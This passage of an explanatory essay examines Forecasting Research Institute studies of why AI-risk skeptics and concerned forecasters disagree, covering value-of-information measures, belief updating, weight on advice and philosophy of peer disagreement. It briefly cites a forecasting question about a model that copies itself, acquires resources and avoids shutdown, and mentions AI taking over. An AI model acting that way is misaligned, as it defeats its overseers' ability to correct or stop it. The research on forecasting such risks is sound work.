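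The constraint caps a person's VOI at the entropy of their forecast, because even a perfect answer to U could only remove all of their uncertainty. The cap is 0.244 for someone at 25% but only 0.0034 for someone at 0.1%. By this measure, the median skeptic would therefore get less information from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen than Riley expects to get from the opinions of five researchers.

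### Percent of maximum

FRI therefore also reports the percent of maximum (POM), which divides VOI by the most that person could learn:

> POM = VOI / H(P(U))

Riley's POM is 0.0064 / 0.2653, or 2.43% when calculated from unrounded figures. Riley expects the answer about the researchers to remove about a fortieth of Riley's own uncertainty about U.

POM corrects for the way a low starting forecast limits VOI. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure partly because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. VOI still gives more weight to the change from 15%, whose KL divergence is almost nine times that of the change from 0.1%, though squared differences would make it 900 times as large. POM divides each divergence by the entropy of the starting forecast, which reverses the order, giving 0.8% for the change from 15% and 4.9% for the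 change from 0.1%.

The choice between VOI and POM can change which questions look important. The METR question, about a model that can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, ranked eighth for the skeptics by median VOI but second by median POM.

Few questions about the next several years can settle much about 2100, so a POM of 2.43% is less small than it sounds. When FRI took the question with the highest POM for each participant, the median was 5.29% in the concerned group and 9.53% in the skeptical group. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked eight superforecasters to rate questions about extinction from AI. The best of those developed from interviews with experts had an average POM of 6.34%, compared with 0.28% for the best of ten popular AI questions taken from forecasting platforms.

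POM doesn't measure how far a forecast would move, or in which direction. A skeptic at 0.1% might see a 10% chance of rising to 1% and otherwise expect to drop to zero. This person's POM is 29%, twelve times Riley's, but their forecast would stay far below the concerned group's. A high POM means that a question matters a lot relative to a person's uncertainty, which may be small because the person is overconfident.

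Group figures need even more care, because the median of individual VOIs can differ greatly from a VOI calculated from the group's median answers. Rosenberg and colleagues report the median of individual VOIs. The skeptics' median answers on the METR question (a 1% chance of a finding that would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1%) would give a VOI of 0.000063, but the published median is about eighty times smaller. McCaslin and colleagues likewise warn that the average change in a group's forecasts can suggest a quite different conclusion from its average POM. Readers can check individual cases in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public package of data and code that contains each participant's conditional forecasts.

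### Value of discrimination

VOI concerns one person. For two people who disagree, FRI uses the value of discrimination (VOD), which is how much their disagreement should shrink once they both know the answer to a crux. A negative VOD means their disagreement should grow.

Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement by how much each person's log score would gain from switching to the other's forecast if the other were right. The disagreement between forecasts a and b is the sum of the two gains, D(a, b) + D(b, a). In their illustration, Alice puts the chance of "AI doom" at 60% and Bob puts it at 1%, so their disagreement is about 1.28. If AGI arrived, Bob would agree with Alice and the disagreement would vanish. If it didn't, Bob would drop to 0.4% while Alice stayed at 60%, and the disagreement would grow to about 1.5.

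Alice and Bob also disagree about whether AGI will arrive. She says 99% and he says 1%, so they have no shared probability for weighting the two results. FRI converts each probability into odds, p/(1 − p), and takes the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two odds. Alice's odds are 99 to 1 and Bob's are 1 to 99, so the combined odds are even, a probability of 50%. The expected disagreement is then half of 1.5, and VOD is about 0.52.

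In full, with P*(C) as the combined probability, the formula is:

> VOD = disagreement now − [P*(C) × disagreement if C + (1 − P*(C)) × disagreement if not C]

FRI prefers the geometric mean of odds because it regards probabilities as more multiplicative than additive. With this average, the combined chances that C happens and that it doesn't also add up to 100%, unlike with the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves.

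#### Riley and Claire

FRI illustrates the question about alignment researchers by pairing Riley with Claire, a skeptic. Their VOD for this question is the median among all pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. Claire put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.0000001%, or one in a billion, and wouldn't change this whatever the researchers did. Claire gave the researchers a 1% chance of changing their minds, compared with Riley's 20%.

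Riley's odds on C are 1 to 4 and Claire's are 1 to 99. The geometric mean is about 1 to 20, a combined probability of 4.8%. The calculation then runs as follows:

| Situation | Combined chance | Gap in percentage points | Disagreement by KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | – | 30 | 2.590 |
| The researchers change their minds | 4.8% | 15 | 1.237 |
| The researchers don't change their minds | 95.2% | 33.75 | 2.939 |

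The expected disagreement afterwards is 2.857, so VOD is 2.590 − 2.857, or about −0.27. FRI divides this by the present disagreement, which is the most that any crux could remove, and gets −10.33%. The disagreement is therefore expected to grow by about a tenth.

Rosenberg and colleagues also say that the gap between Riley and Claire should grow from 30 points to 33.1. This appears to be a mistake, because 33.1 is 30 increased by 10.33%, and they note that the 10.33% refers to disagreement measured by KL divergence. Averaging the gaps of 15 and 33.75 points, weighted by the combined probabilities, gives 32.9.

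The same thing seems to have happened with the study's best-known result about convergence. According to the report, the METR question should narrow the gap between Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a member of the concerned group, from 22.7 to 21.48 points. That 5.35% reduction again comes from the KL calculation. A plain average of the gaps gives 21.7 points, so the expected reduction is 1.0 point instead of 1.2. These differences are too small to affect any conclusion.

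Claire, the only skeptic who began at 0.0000001%, later said this was a typo for one in a million (0.0001%). Correcting it raises the expected growth in disagreement only from 10.3% to 10.8%.

The combined probability matters much more. Riley sees a 20% chance of a 15-point gap and an 80% chance of a 33.75-point gap, which averages exactly 30 points, so Riley doesn't expect the gap to grow. It grows in FRI's calculation because Claire thinks the researchers are much less likely to change their minds than Riley does, and the combined probability of 4.8% lies between the two views. If Claire had also said 20%, the expected gap would have stayed at 30 points, although Claire would still have been ignoring the researchers completely. Measured by KL divergence, the disagreement would have grown by only about 0.3%.

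This applies to any two people with consistent forecasts. If they agree on how likely C is, and neither outcome would make one person's forecast overtake the other's, they should expect the gap in percentage points to stay the same on average. So a negative VOD isn't a direct measure of distrust. Their responses to the researchers are plainer evidence about trust. Riley would halve their own forecast if the researchers halved theirs, while Claire's forecast wouldn't change at all.

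A question can have a positive VOD even if only one person's forecast would change much. If METR or a similar group made the finding, Yael's forecast would rise from 22.9% to 30.5% and Blake's only from 0.20% to 0.22%, so the gap would widen. If nobody made it by the end of 2030, Yael's forecast would fall to 19.4% and Blake's would barely change. The two should converge mainly because the finding probably won't be made and its absence would reassure Yael.

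### Assumptions behind the calculation

The imputed forecast is only as accurate as the three answers used to calculate it. Suppose a skeptic puts the probability of U at 0.1%, sees a 5% chance of C, and would raise their forecast for U to 3% if C happened. Those answers imply a 0.15% chance that both C and U happen, which is more than the skeptic's 0.1% for U overall, so P(U|not C) comes out negative. Smaller inconsistencies are harder to spot because they still produce a plausible number. Yael admitted that one answer about the METR question conflicted somewhat with an answer to another question.

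Participants also had little time for most of these judgments. The question about alignment researchers was one of the ten-minute flash forecasts. FRI asked the METR question twice in almost the same words, first as a flash forecast and later as a full question. The skeptics' median forecast if the finding occurred rose from 0.25% in the flash version to 1% in the full version, and their median VOI rose more than a hundredfold. The concerned group's median VOI hardly changed. Participants had discussed the subject in the meantime and may have reconsidered their first answers, but the skeptics' flash results should still be treated as rough estimates.

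Even a consistent answer is a forecaster's prediction of how they will react. Riley says now that they would drop to 15%, but in 2030 they might find reasons to dismiss the researchers' change of mind, or might move further toward the researchers' view than they now expect. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking whether forecasters update as they said they would once questions start to resolve in 2030. Weight on advice measures how far people actually move toward another person's estimate after hearing it.

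*CruxBench* avoids this problem by using changes that have already happened. Dai and colleagues compare the average price of a bet on the prediction market Polymarket in the 24 hours before a crux resolves with the average price in the 24 hours after. They see only what happened to the price after the actual answer, not what would have happened after the other one, so they can estimate average VOI over many cruxes but not the VOI of a single one. Market prices also don't show which people trust one another, and a market can't test beliefs about a catastrophe in 2100 in time to be useful.

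Answers are hardest to interpret when they depend on what participants imagined C to involve. FRI asked for the probability of U "conditional on this question resolving positively". Participants could have taken this to mean the effect of the event with everything else unchanged, or a forecast that also accounts for what the event reveals about the world in 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most took it in the second way. They give the example of new AI regulations, which might reduce the danger but might also be a sign that AI had become alarming enough for governments to act. A forecaster could therefore think the regulations were helpful and still become more worried on hearing of them.

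Two people may also imagine different versions of the same event. James, a skeptic, noted that a model could meet METR's three criteria "in a very weak" form without harming anyone. Someone who already expects dangerous AI will probably picture something worse and update more for that reason alone.

The question about alignment researchers has the same ambiguity. If the researchers halved their forecasts because of a breakthrough in controlling AI, Riley might be responding to the breakthrough as well as to their opinion of it. Rosenberg and colleagues distinguish between deferring to peers and treating their change of mind as a sign of important new information. They think the second is more likely, but leave separating the two to future work. Gus, a skeptic, said of the same question that any update would depend on why the researchers were changing their minds.

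## Did either side move after hearing the other?

Conditional forecasts show only how people expect to change their minds. Both FRI studies also recorded whether participants changed their minds after hearing the other side's arguments. Someone who trusts a person they disagree with should move at least partway toward that person's view.

Hardly anyone changed their views much in the 2022 tournament, even after superforecasters and experts had argued in the same teams. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs", and the largest disagreement was about AI. At the end, the AI experts still rated extinction from AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did.

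The 2023 study gave people much more time on a single subject. Rosenberg and colleagues report these forecasts of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 from the start and end of the eight weeks:

| | Concerned group | Skeptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 25% → 20% | 0.10% → 0.12% |
| Mean | 28.4% → 23.8% | 0.54% → 0.46% |
| Lowest forecast | 4% → 2.4% | 0.0000001% → 0.0001% |
| Highest forecast | 65% → 55% | 3% → 2% |
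| People who raised their forecast | 0 | 5, plus 1 who corrected a typo |
| People who lowered it | 6 | 4 |
| People who kept it | 5 | 1 |

The medians moved slightly closer together, which Rosenberg and colleagues call "mild convergence", but the skeptics' mean fell, moving away from the concerned group. One skeptic began at 3% and none finished above 2%, so that person's forecast dropped by at least a percentage point, which alone is enough to explain the fall in the mean. Five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, so the group had no clear direction.

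Everyone in the concerned group who changed their forecasts lowered them. If rises and falls had been equally likely, the chance that all six changes would be falls was only 1 in 64. Something probably influenced the group as a whole, but it wasn't necessarily the skeptics' arguments.

### Why six people became less worried

OpenAI had released its language model GPT-4 shortly before the study began, and regulators and the public were starting to react. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts gave this reaction as their reason:

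- One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in research now looked more likely. This person mentioned a public statement by "most of the leading figures", probably the one in which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of others in calling extinction from AI a global priority.
- One went from 25% to 20% because the relevant people were taking the risk even more seriously than expected.
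- One went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which had not really been part of this person's original model.

Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose. Another now thought it more likely that AI would take over without causing what the study defined as an existential catastrophe. The last gave no reason.

The three people who cited policy account for most of the fall in the group's mean. The mean fell by 4.6 points, which means the 11 forecasts fell by about 51 points combined. The three contributed 38 of those points, including 30 from one person. If the three had kept their original forecasts, the mean would have fallen by only about one point.

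The skeptics may still have contributed to the three changes. They had argued throughout that society would respond to the danger. In the final survey, Blake wrote that humans have "a far stronger collective sense of self preservation" than the concerned group seemed to think. A participant who had left regulation out of their model, and then spent weeks talking to people who kept bringing it up, might well have taken more notice of the news. The participants' stated reasons don't show how much of each change was due to the news and how much to the skeptics' arguments, and people often don't know what changed their minds.

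These changes also cast some doubt on the conditional forecasts. Concerned participants had often said that adopting particular policies would hardly change their estimate of the risk, but a few of them later changed it substantially because policymakers were paying attention. Rosenberg and colleagues say this seems inconsistent. Perhaps a general shift in political mood matters more to people than any single law, but it is at least as likely that the participants misjudged how they would react.

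In the *Risk Analysis* version of the study, the team concludes more bluntly that neither group changed its long-term forecasts. That is a fair description of the skeptics, but it fits the concerned group only if one excludes the changes its members attributed to the news.

### How much weight did each side give the other?

Psychologists have a standard way to measure how far people defer to someone else's opinion. In a judge-advisor experiment, a participant (the judge) makes an estimate, such as the year of a historical event, then sees another person's estimate and gives a final answer. The judge's weight on advice is the share of the distance to the other estimate that they move:

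> weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a judge first says 1800, hears 1900 and settles on 1830, their weight on advice is 30%. Someone who thinks the adviser is as well informed as they are should move about halfway, but people typically move only about a third of the way. In experiments by the psychologist Ilan Yaniv, people who knew more about the subject discounted advice more heavily, and people also gave less weight to advice that was further from their first estimate. Both findings suggest that people would move little in FRI's study, where well-informed people disagreed by a factor of 250.

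The same formula can be applied to FRI's two groups by treating each group's starting median as advice to the other. The medians were 24.9 percentage points apart. The concerned group moved 5 points, or 20% of the way, and the skeptics moved 0.02 points, or 0.08% of the way. On this measure, the concerned group was fairly open to the skeptics' view, while the skeptics gave almost no weight to the concerned group's.

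This comparison depends heavily on the choice of scale. In odds, the concerned group went from 1 to 3 to 1 to 4, so its odds fell by a factor of 1.33. The skeptics' odds rose by a factor of 1.2, from 1 to 999 to about 1 to 832. On a log-odds scale, which takes the logarithm of the odds so that equal ratios count as equal distances, the two groups look much more alike:

| Scale | Concerned group's movement | Skeptical group's movement |
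|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20% of the gap | 0.08% of the gap |
| Log-odds | 5% of the gap | 3% of the gap |

The difference between the scales is clearest if both sides meet halfway. In percentage points, the midpoint is about 12.6%, which would require the concerned group to halve its forecast and the skeptics to multiply theirs by more than 120. In log-odds, the midpoint is about 1.8%, and each side's odds would change by a factor of about 18. A skeptic who went from 0.1% to 1.8% would have changed their mind a great deal, but would have closed only 7% of the gap between the groups in percentage points.

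Log-odds are the better scale for judging who was persuaded, because they reflect the strength of evidence. Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies a person's odds by how much more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The concerned group moved from 25% to 20%, as if it had received evidence favoring the skeptics by 1.33 to 1. The skeptics moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, as if they had received evidence favoring the concerned group by 1.2 to 1. Either group would have needed evidence of about 333 to 1 to adopt the other's view completely. Percentage points matter more for decisions, since the concerned group's drop removes far more expected harm than the skeptics' rise adds. But they make the skeptics look much less willing to move than the concerned group, mainly because the skeptics started so close to zero.

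The participant who went from 60% to 30% moved half of the way to the skeptics' median in percentage points and 17% of the way in log-odds. This was by far the largest of the changes explained by policy, but the participant's new estimate was still 300 times the skeptics' initial median.

These figures include every change over the eight weeks, whether it came from the other group's arguments, the news or a participant's own further thought, so they are best read as upper limits on the effect of hearing the other side. FRI had no comparison group of similar people who made forecasts in April and again in May without talking to their opponents, so nobody knows how much the forecasts would have changed anyway. The figures would be too low if the news had pushed people away from the other side's view and hidden the effect of its arguments. GPT-4's abilities could have done this by alarming the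 concerned group, but none of the reasons that group's members gave for changing their forecasts suggests it.

The results also cover only changes during the eight weeks. In a judge-advisor experiment, judges make their first estimate before they hear anyone else's. But FRI's skeptics had already taken part in the tournament, and people who work on AI safety have almost certainly heard that others think they exaggerate. Participants may therefore have partly adjusted their estimates for the other side's views before the study began.

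### Had they failed to understand each other?

Several readers of the tournament's results thought the two sides had never really engaged. Scott Alexander thought the discussion of AI had been too rushed. Rosenberg and colleagues cite others who made similar points. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and wrote that he "was unprepared to explain why I thought AI was underhyped in 2022". Damien Laird recalled in a post-mortem that comments and messages tailed off over the months. Some readers instead suspected that the experts had spent too much time with people who shared their worldview and too little with thoughtful skeptics.

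If any of these critics had found the main cause, more time and better opponents should have narrowed the gap. The two sides could also have talked for eight weeks without taking much in, so FRI tested whether participants understood the opposing case. Participants had to summarize their partner's view in the fortnightly calls, and in a survey at the end FRI asked them for the three best arguments on each side.

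The two groups gave similar descriptions of each side's case. Both wrote that skeptics think many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. Both wrote that the concerned group thinks AI is progressing quickly, alignment is a hard technical problem, and developers have incentives to be careless. Blake, a skeptic, complained of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness" when presenting the concerned group's case.

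The lists differ in some ways that matter. The skeptics also argued that 2100 is too soon for AI to be that dangerous, and that there is little reason to think AI would want to harm large numbers of people. Neither argument is a main heading in FRI's summary of what the concerned group wrote about the skeptics, although a few individual answers came close. Rosenberg and colleagues trace the whole dispute to four questions, and these arguments concern two of them, timing and goals.

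The skeptics in turn left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, the "default-failure" view that humanity will survive only if many things go right. They replaced it with an argument the concerned group made much less often, which is that people should be very cautious about extreme dangers, even unlikely ones. A skeptic can fully accept that argument and still put the risk at 0.1%.

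Participants may have understood the arguments they left out but thought them weaker, since the survey asked only for the best three. FRI's own researchers also judged how well the arguments matched. A harder test would be to mix genuine and imitation arguments and ask members of each group to pick out the ones their own side wrote.

Early in their report, Rosenberg and colleagues say they found "moderate evidence" against the idea that poor engagement or misunderstanding explains the disagreement. In the conclusion, they call it "strong evidence". "Moderate" seems more accurate, because some participants said that the other group misunderstood their arguments or had its facts wrong, and the researchers allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

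Hostility doesn't seem to explain the result either. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned group, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the skeptics, and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. The concerned group was less satisfied overall, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance.

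People can understand an argument and still reject one of its premises. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, applies this idea to debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast. It sorts each side's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones to find where the speakers disagree. Explaining a causal premise more clearly will help someone who misheard it, but someone who understood it and thinks the world works differently needs another reason to change their mind.

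### The effect of choosing people who disagree

FRI selected its participants for their disagreement, which may be a simpler explanation for why they didn't move. One critic pointed out online that failing to convince superforecasters picked for their doubts is quite different from failing to convince randomly chosen ones. The selection was stronger than it appears because FRI chose the skeptics by their forecasts in the 2022 tournament, where they had already met people who were worried about AI. Anyone whom those discussions had persuaded to go above 1% was ineligible.

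The concerned participants were also a selected group. Many had chosen to work on AI safety, and FRI looked for people who could argue the case well. Such people have usually heard the common objections and have answers ready.

One of the two domain experts in the skeptical group agreed that selection mattered but thought the result was still informative. FRI had chosen the skeptics for their low initial forecasts, but they could have found flaws in their earlier thinking and gone up by a few percentage points. This is a good reply, because a skeptic who went from 0.1% to 3% would have multiplied their estimate by 30 while staying far below the concerned group. The highest final forecast among the skeptics was 2%.

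The tournament adds a little evidence here, because FRI didn't choose its broad sample of superforecasters for their views on AI, and they also moved very little. But the critics had a point that its discussions were spread thinly, and the discussion of AI was hurried. The other study allowed long discussion but used a hand-picked sample. Nobody has yet put randomly chosen superforecasters through that study's 80-hour process. They would probably not move very far, since both studies found little movement, though they might well move further than the 11 skeptics did.

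### Argument without new evidence

Adversarial collaborations in other fields don't often end with one side adopting the other's view either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars asked said that such a project had led them or their adversary to shift beliefs in some way, 24% described no shift, and about 41% gave answers too complicated to count either way. Scholars rarely abandoned their original theory, but many came away with a more precise idea of when it held. One said that the studies had shown when their own intuition was right and when their collaborator's was.

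FRI's participants changed their answers more often. Leaving aside the corrected typo, 15 of the 22 ended with a different number than they started with. But a numerical forecast records changes that few people would mention if asked whether they had changed their minds, and most of these changes were very small compared with the gap between the two sides.

Researchers in an adversarial collaboration often design a study together and then see the result. One scholar learned from such a result when each intuition held. FRI's participants could agree on what to look for, but most of their questions won't resolve until 2030. During the eight-week project, each side had mainly the other's reasoning to go on, and the skeptics were especially reluctant to change a forecast because of theoretical arguments. The public reaction to GPT-4 was the one large source of new evidence in those weeks, and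 it was the reason concerned participants gave most often for changing their forecasts.

### A public event in 2026

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a more recent survey, taken at Harvard in March 2026, in which people changed their answers within about an hour. Nate Soares, one of the five alignment researchers named in FRI's question, gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Eighty-nine people answered the survey both before and after the event. It asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

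The mean answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 went up and six went down. How much people already knew about the subject made a large difference:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
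| Expert (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

This fits the FRI results fairly well. People who are new to an argument can learn from hearing it, while those who already know it have mostly decided how convincing they find it. Yaniv found that better-informed people discount advice more, which would predict the same pattern. The groups had given similar answers beforehand, so the newcomers didn't simply have more room to rise.

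Still, the study can't show that the arguments themselves caused the changes. Soares and Kestin, who wrote the paper, were also the speaker and the moderator. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker even in an anonymous poll. The second survey came straight after the event, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted. Only that survey asked people how much they had known beforehand, and having just heard a striking new argument might have led some to underestimate it. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, which is far too few to show that experts become less worried when they hear both sides.

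## Is it reasonable to give more weight to people who think as you do?

The skeptics expected to learn more from whether superforecasters would change their minds about AI than from any other question FRI asked about events before 2030. The concerned group expected to learn most from whether alignment researchers would change theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues favor informational influence as the explanation, though they haven't tested it. In this kind of influence, people take their peers' change of mind as a sign that something surprising has been discovered. The alternative is normative influence, in which people defer to their social or intellectual circle regardless of its reasons.

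A skeptic might follow superforecasters because they tend to notice things early, or just to agree with colleagues. Both motives could produce the same forecasts, but only the first bears on whether superforecasters are right about AI. A skeptic who wants to agree with colleagues would adopt the superforecasters' view just as readily if it were wrong.

### Trust as a likelihood ratio

A forecaster can treat a group's change of mind as evidence like any other. The factor by which evidence multiplies a person's odds under Bayes' rule is called its likelihood ratio:

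> likelihood ratio = P(C|U) / P(C|not U)

Riley gives a 30% chance of a catastrophe, a 20% chance that the researchers halve their forecasts, and a 15% chance of a catastrophe if they do. The last two figures imply a 3% chance that the researchers halve their forecasts and a catastrophe happens anyway. That is a tenth of Riley's 30%, so if a catastrophe is coming, Riley thinks there is a 10% chance that the researchers will halve their forecasts. If no catastrophe is coming, which Riley gives a 70% chance, the remaining 17 percentage points imply about a 24% chance that they will.

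The ratio is 10/24, or about 0.41. Multiplying Riley's odds of 3 to 7 by 0.41 gives odds of 0.18, which is again a probability of 15%. Riley would treat the researchers' softening as evidence of about 2.4 to 1 against a catastrophe. Claire, the skeptic whose forecast wouldn't change, has a ratio of 1. A ratio above 1 would mean that the researchers' reassurance made someone more worried.

Unlike value of information, the ratio of the odds after the news to the odds before it doesn't shrink when the news is unlikely. It also makes people with very different starting forecasts easier to compare. FRI's question about superforecasters asked whether the median XPT superforecaster's forecast of extinction from AI would rise from 0.4% to at least 5%. If it did, the median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, raising their odds by a factor of about 10. If the alignment researchers halved their forecasts,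 the median concerned participant would go from 25% to 6%, lowering their odds by a factor of about 5. But the superforecasters would have to multiply their forecast by more than ten, while the researchers would only have to halve theirs, so this doesn't show that the skeptics trust their peers twice as much as the concerned participants trust theirs.

A ratio of exactly 1 means that people who study AI safety for a living are no more likely to become less worried in a world where AI turns out safe than in one where it destroys humanity, which is a strong claim. A skeptic whose forecast wouldn't change may believe it, or may have thought the effect too small to record, since a ratio of 0.8 would only lower a forecast from 0.1% to 0.08%, and participants had about ten minutes for the question. But the skeptics did sometimes record changes that small. Their median forecast if governments enforced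 a six-month pause in AI research was 0.09%.

### What could justify trusting one group more?

A group's change of mind is informative only if the group responds to the truth. For example, alignment researchers becoming less worried is evidence that AI is becoming safe only if they can tell safe systems from dangerous ones. Otherwise, they would be just as likely to become less worried if AI were not becoming safe.

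Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can judge who is an expert without becoming one. An expert in his weak sense knows a field's evidence and arguments and what its leading figures make of them. An expert in his strong sense also has many true beliefs about the questions the field studies. Field found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This supports the concerned side's claim to weak expertise, but people can know a field better than its critics do and still be wrong, as astrologers are. Whether alignment researchers are experts in the strong sense depends on whether they are right about AI, which is what the two sides dispute.

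Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to judge between rival experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials and third parties' views of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records. He thinks track records may be the best of these, where they exist.

Outsiders have trouble judging experts' arguments because many of the premises are technical. Goldman suggests watching how the experts debate instead. If one expert answers every objection and the other can't, the first probably knows more, though a polished speaker can give the same impression without knowing much. This test wouldn't settle the dispute in FRI's study, where each group had replies to the other's main points.

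#### Bias and surprise

An expert's interests are easier to check. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavorable conclusions in 38% of the work sponsored by nonprofits and 5% of the work sponsored by drug companies. Both sides of the AI dispute could face a similar charge. Alignment researchers' careers depend partly on other people taking the danger seriously, and superforecasters may be reluctant to endorse dramatic predictions because they built their reputations on doubting them. Goldman adds that a bias shared by a whole field is harder for an outsider to spot, because each additional expert seems to confirm the biased view.

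A group's statements are weaker evidence when they match its bias and stronger evidence when they go against it. Suppose a group that leans toward alarm might announce that it has become more worried 60% of the time if a catastrophe is coming and 50% of the time if not. That announcement favors a catastrophe by a ratio of only 1.2 to 1. The same group might announce that it has become *less* worried 2% of the time if a catastrophe is coming and 10% of the time if not, a ratio of 5 to 1 against a catastrophe. The risk-communication column *Expert Disagreement* (2017) advises people who want to convince skeptics to find an expert who leans the other way.

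FRI's two questions about changing minds each describe a group moving against its leaning. In one, alignment researchers become less worried, and in the other, superforecasters become more worried. Either change would be surprising, and that alone should make it informative to everyone. Yet each group expected to learn much less from the other side's change of mind than from its own side's.

Distrust is one possible reason, and another is that the other side would be conceding a point. A skeptic who always thought alignment researchers were exaggerating might expect them to find their mistake eventually, and might learn little when they halve their forecasts. A concerned participant could feel the same about superforecasters who finally reach 5%. FRI didn't ask about the opposite moves, such as alignment researchers doubling their forecasts or superforecasters cutting theirs tenfold, so the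 answers don't show how much of the difference comes from distrusting the other side and how much from seeing it move toward one's own view.

#### Shared evidence

A group's opinion is also less informative when the listener already has the group's evidence. If the researchers became less worried because of a published result that Riley had read and understood, Riley should already have lowered their own forecast. The researchers' reaction would then be informative only if they had noticed something in the result that Riley missed.

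The same reasoning applies to experts who learn from one another. Goldman shows that if expert X already believes a claim H, a second expert Y who agrees adds evidence only if

> P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

Followers who repeat whatever a guru says fail this test because they agree with the guru equally often whether the guru is right or wrong, so even a hundred of them add no evidence that the guru is right.

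FRI's question required at least three of five named researchers to halve their forecasts. Suppose that one researcher lowering their forecast, taken alone, has a ratio of 0.5. If three researchers reached that conclusion separately, the combined ratio would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125, which would take Riley from 30% to 5%. If two of them were following the third, the ratio would stay at 0.5 and Riley should only drop to about 18%. The right ratio is probably somewhere in between, since people in the same field read the same work and influence one another. The superforecasters in the XPT weren't independent either, because they discussed the questions in teams and saw each other's forecasts.

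Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions isn't true in general. It can mislead when nobody knows how reliable the leader is. Someone who chose a leader after carefully comparing several provides some evidence that the leader is good, even if they now repeat everything the leader says.

### Judging others by your own opinions

Goldman's tests are meant for novices, who have no opinions on the subject or don't trust the ones they have. FRI's participants had opinions and trusted them. Goldman describes how experts in this position judge each other, using the philosopher Philip Kitcher's term "calibration". A scientist calibrates a colleague by checking the colleague's opinions against their own.

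A simple calculation seems to support giving more weight to people who agree with you. Suppose Riley meets an adviser who is equally likely to be reliable or just guessing, where a reliable adviser answers yes-or-no questions correctly nine times out of ten. Riley is 90% sure that some claim is true. A reliable adviser would agree with Riley 82% of the time, and a guesser 50% of the time. If the adviser agrees, Riley should therefore raise the chance that the adviser is reliable from 50% to 62%, and if the adviser disagrees, Riley should lower it to 26%. After three agreements on separate questions, the chance would be 82%, and after three disagreements, less than 5%.

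Riley started with no preference for like-minded people and no wish to please anyone, yet ended up trusting like-minded people far more. But the calculation assumes, without testing it, that Riley is right 90% of the time. If Riley's views on the subject are mistaken, the same steps will lead Riley to trust people who make the same mistakes.

#### The equal weight view

Some philosophers think this problem is serious enough to rule out favoring your own side. They hold the equal weight view, which says that when you find that an epistemic peer disagrees with you, you should think there is only a 50% chance that you are right. *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism* (Vavova, 2014) follows the philosopher Adam Elga in defining your peer on a question as someone who you think would be as likely as you to be mistaken if the two of you disagreed about it.

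In a thought experiment, two friends watch many horse races and sometimes disagree about which horse won. They start out thinking they are equally good judges, and they never learn the official results. If one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right in each dispute, then after 100 disputes that person would expect to have been right in about 70 and could conclude that they were the better judge. That conclusion would be absurd, because the friends have learned only that they often disagree.

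The obvious objection is that the view seems too demanding. It seems to require everyone to give up their convictions about politics, religion and AI, because plenty of intelligent, well-informed people disagree about them.

Elga and other defenders of the equal weight view answer that opponents in such disputes usually don't count as peers. If you disagree with a friend about a long multiplication, you can judge the friend's arithmetic by their training and past success, without relying on your own answer. But a dispute about abortion is connected to other disputes about rights, souls and when life-saving treatment may stop. Someone who thinks a friend is wrong about most of these will also expect the friend to be wrong about abortion, however intelligent the friend is. The equal weight view then allows them to give the friend's opinion less weight than their own, and the people they do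 count as peers will mostly agree with them already.

This describes FRI's two groups rather well. A skeptic who thinks alignment researchers are wrong about extinction probably also thinks they are wrong about explosive economic growth, about AI developing a drive for power, and about how far to trust long theoretical arguments. Superforecasters tend to share the skeptic's views on all of these, so the skeptic sees them as more reliable on extinction too. A concerned participant can use the same reasoning to see superforecasters as less reliable.

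#### Does this beg the question?

The trouble with this defense is that each side uses one disputed opinion to dismiss people who disagree about another. Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, argues that you must assess an opponent's credentials independently of your own reasoning about the disputed question. Otherwise you could dismiss any number of experts by saying they must be wrong this time because you are right.

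Vavova illustrates the rule with two friends who split a restaurant bill. One calculates a share of $43 and the other $49. They have been right equally often, so neither can say, "I got $43, and that's the correct answer, so you must have made the mistake." Philosophers who accept this rule usually conclude that people should often become less confident when they learn of a disagreement, a position called conciliationism.

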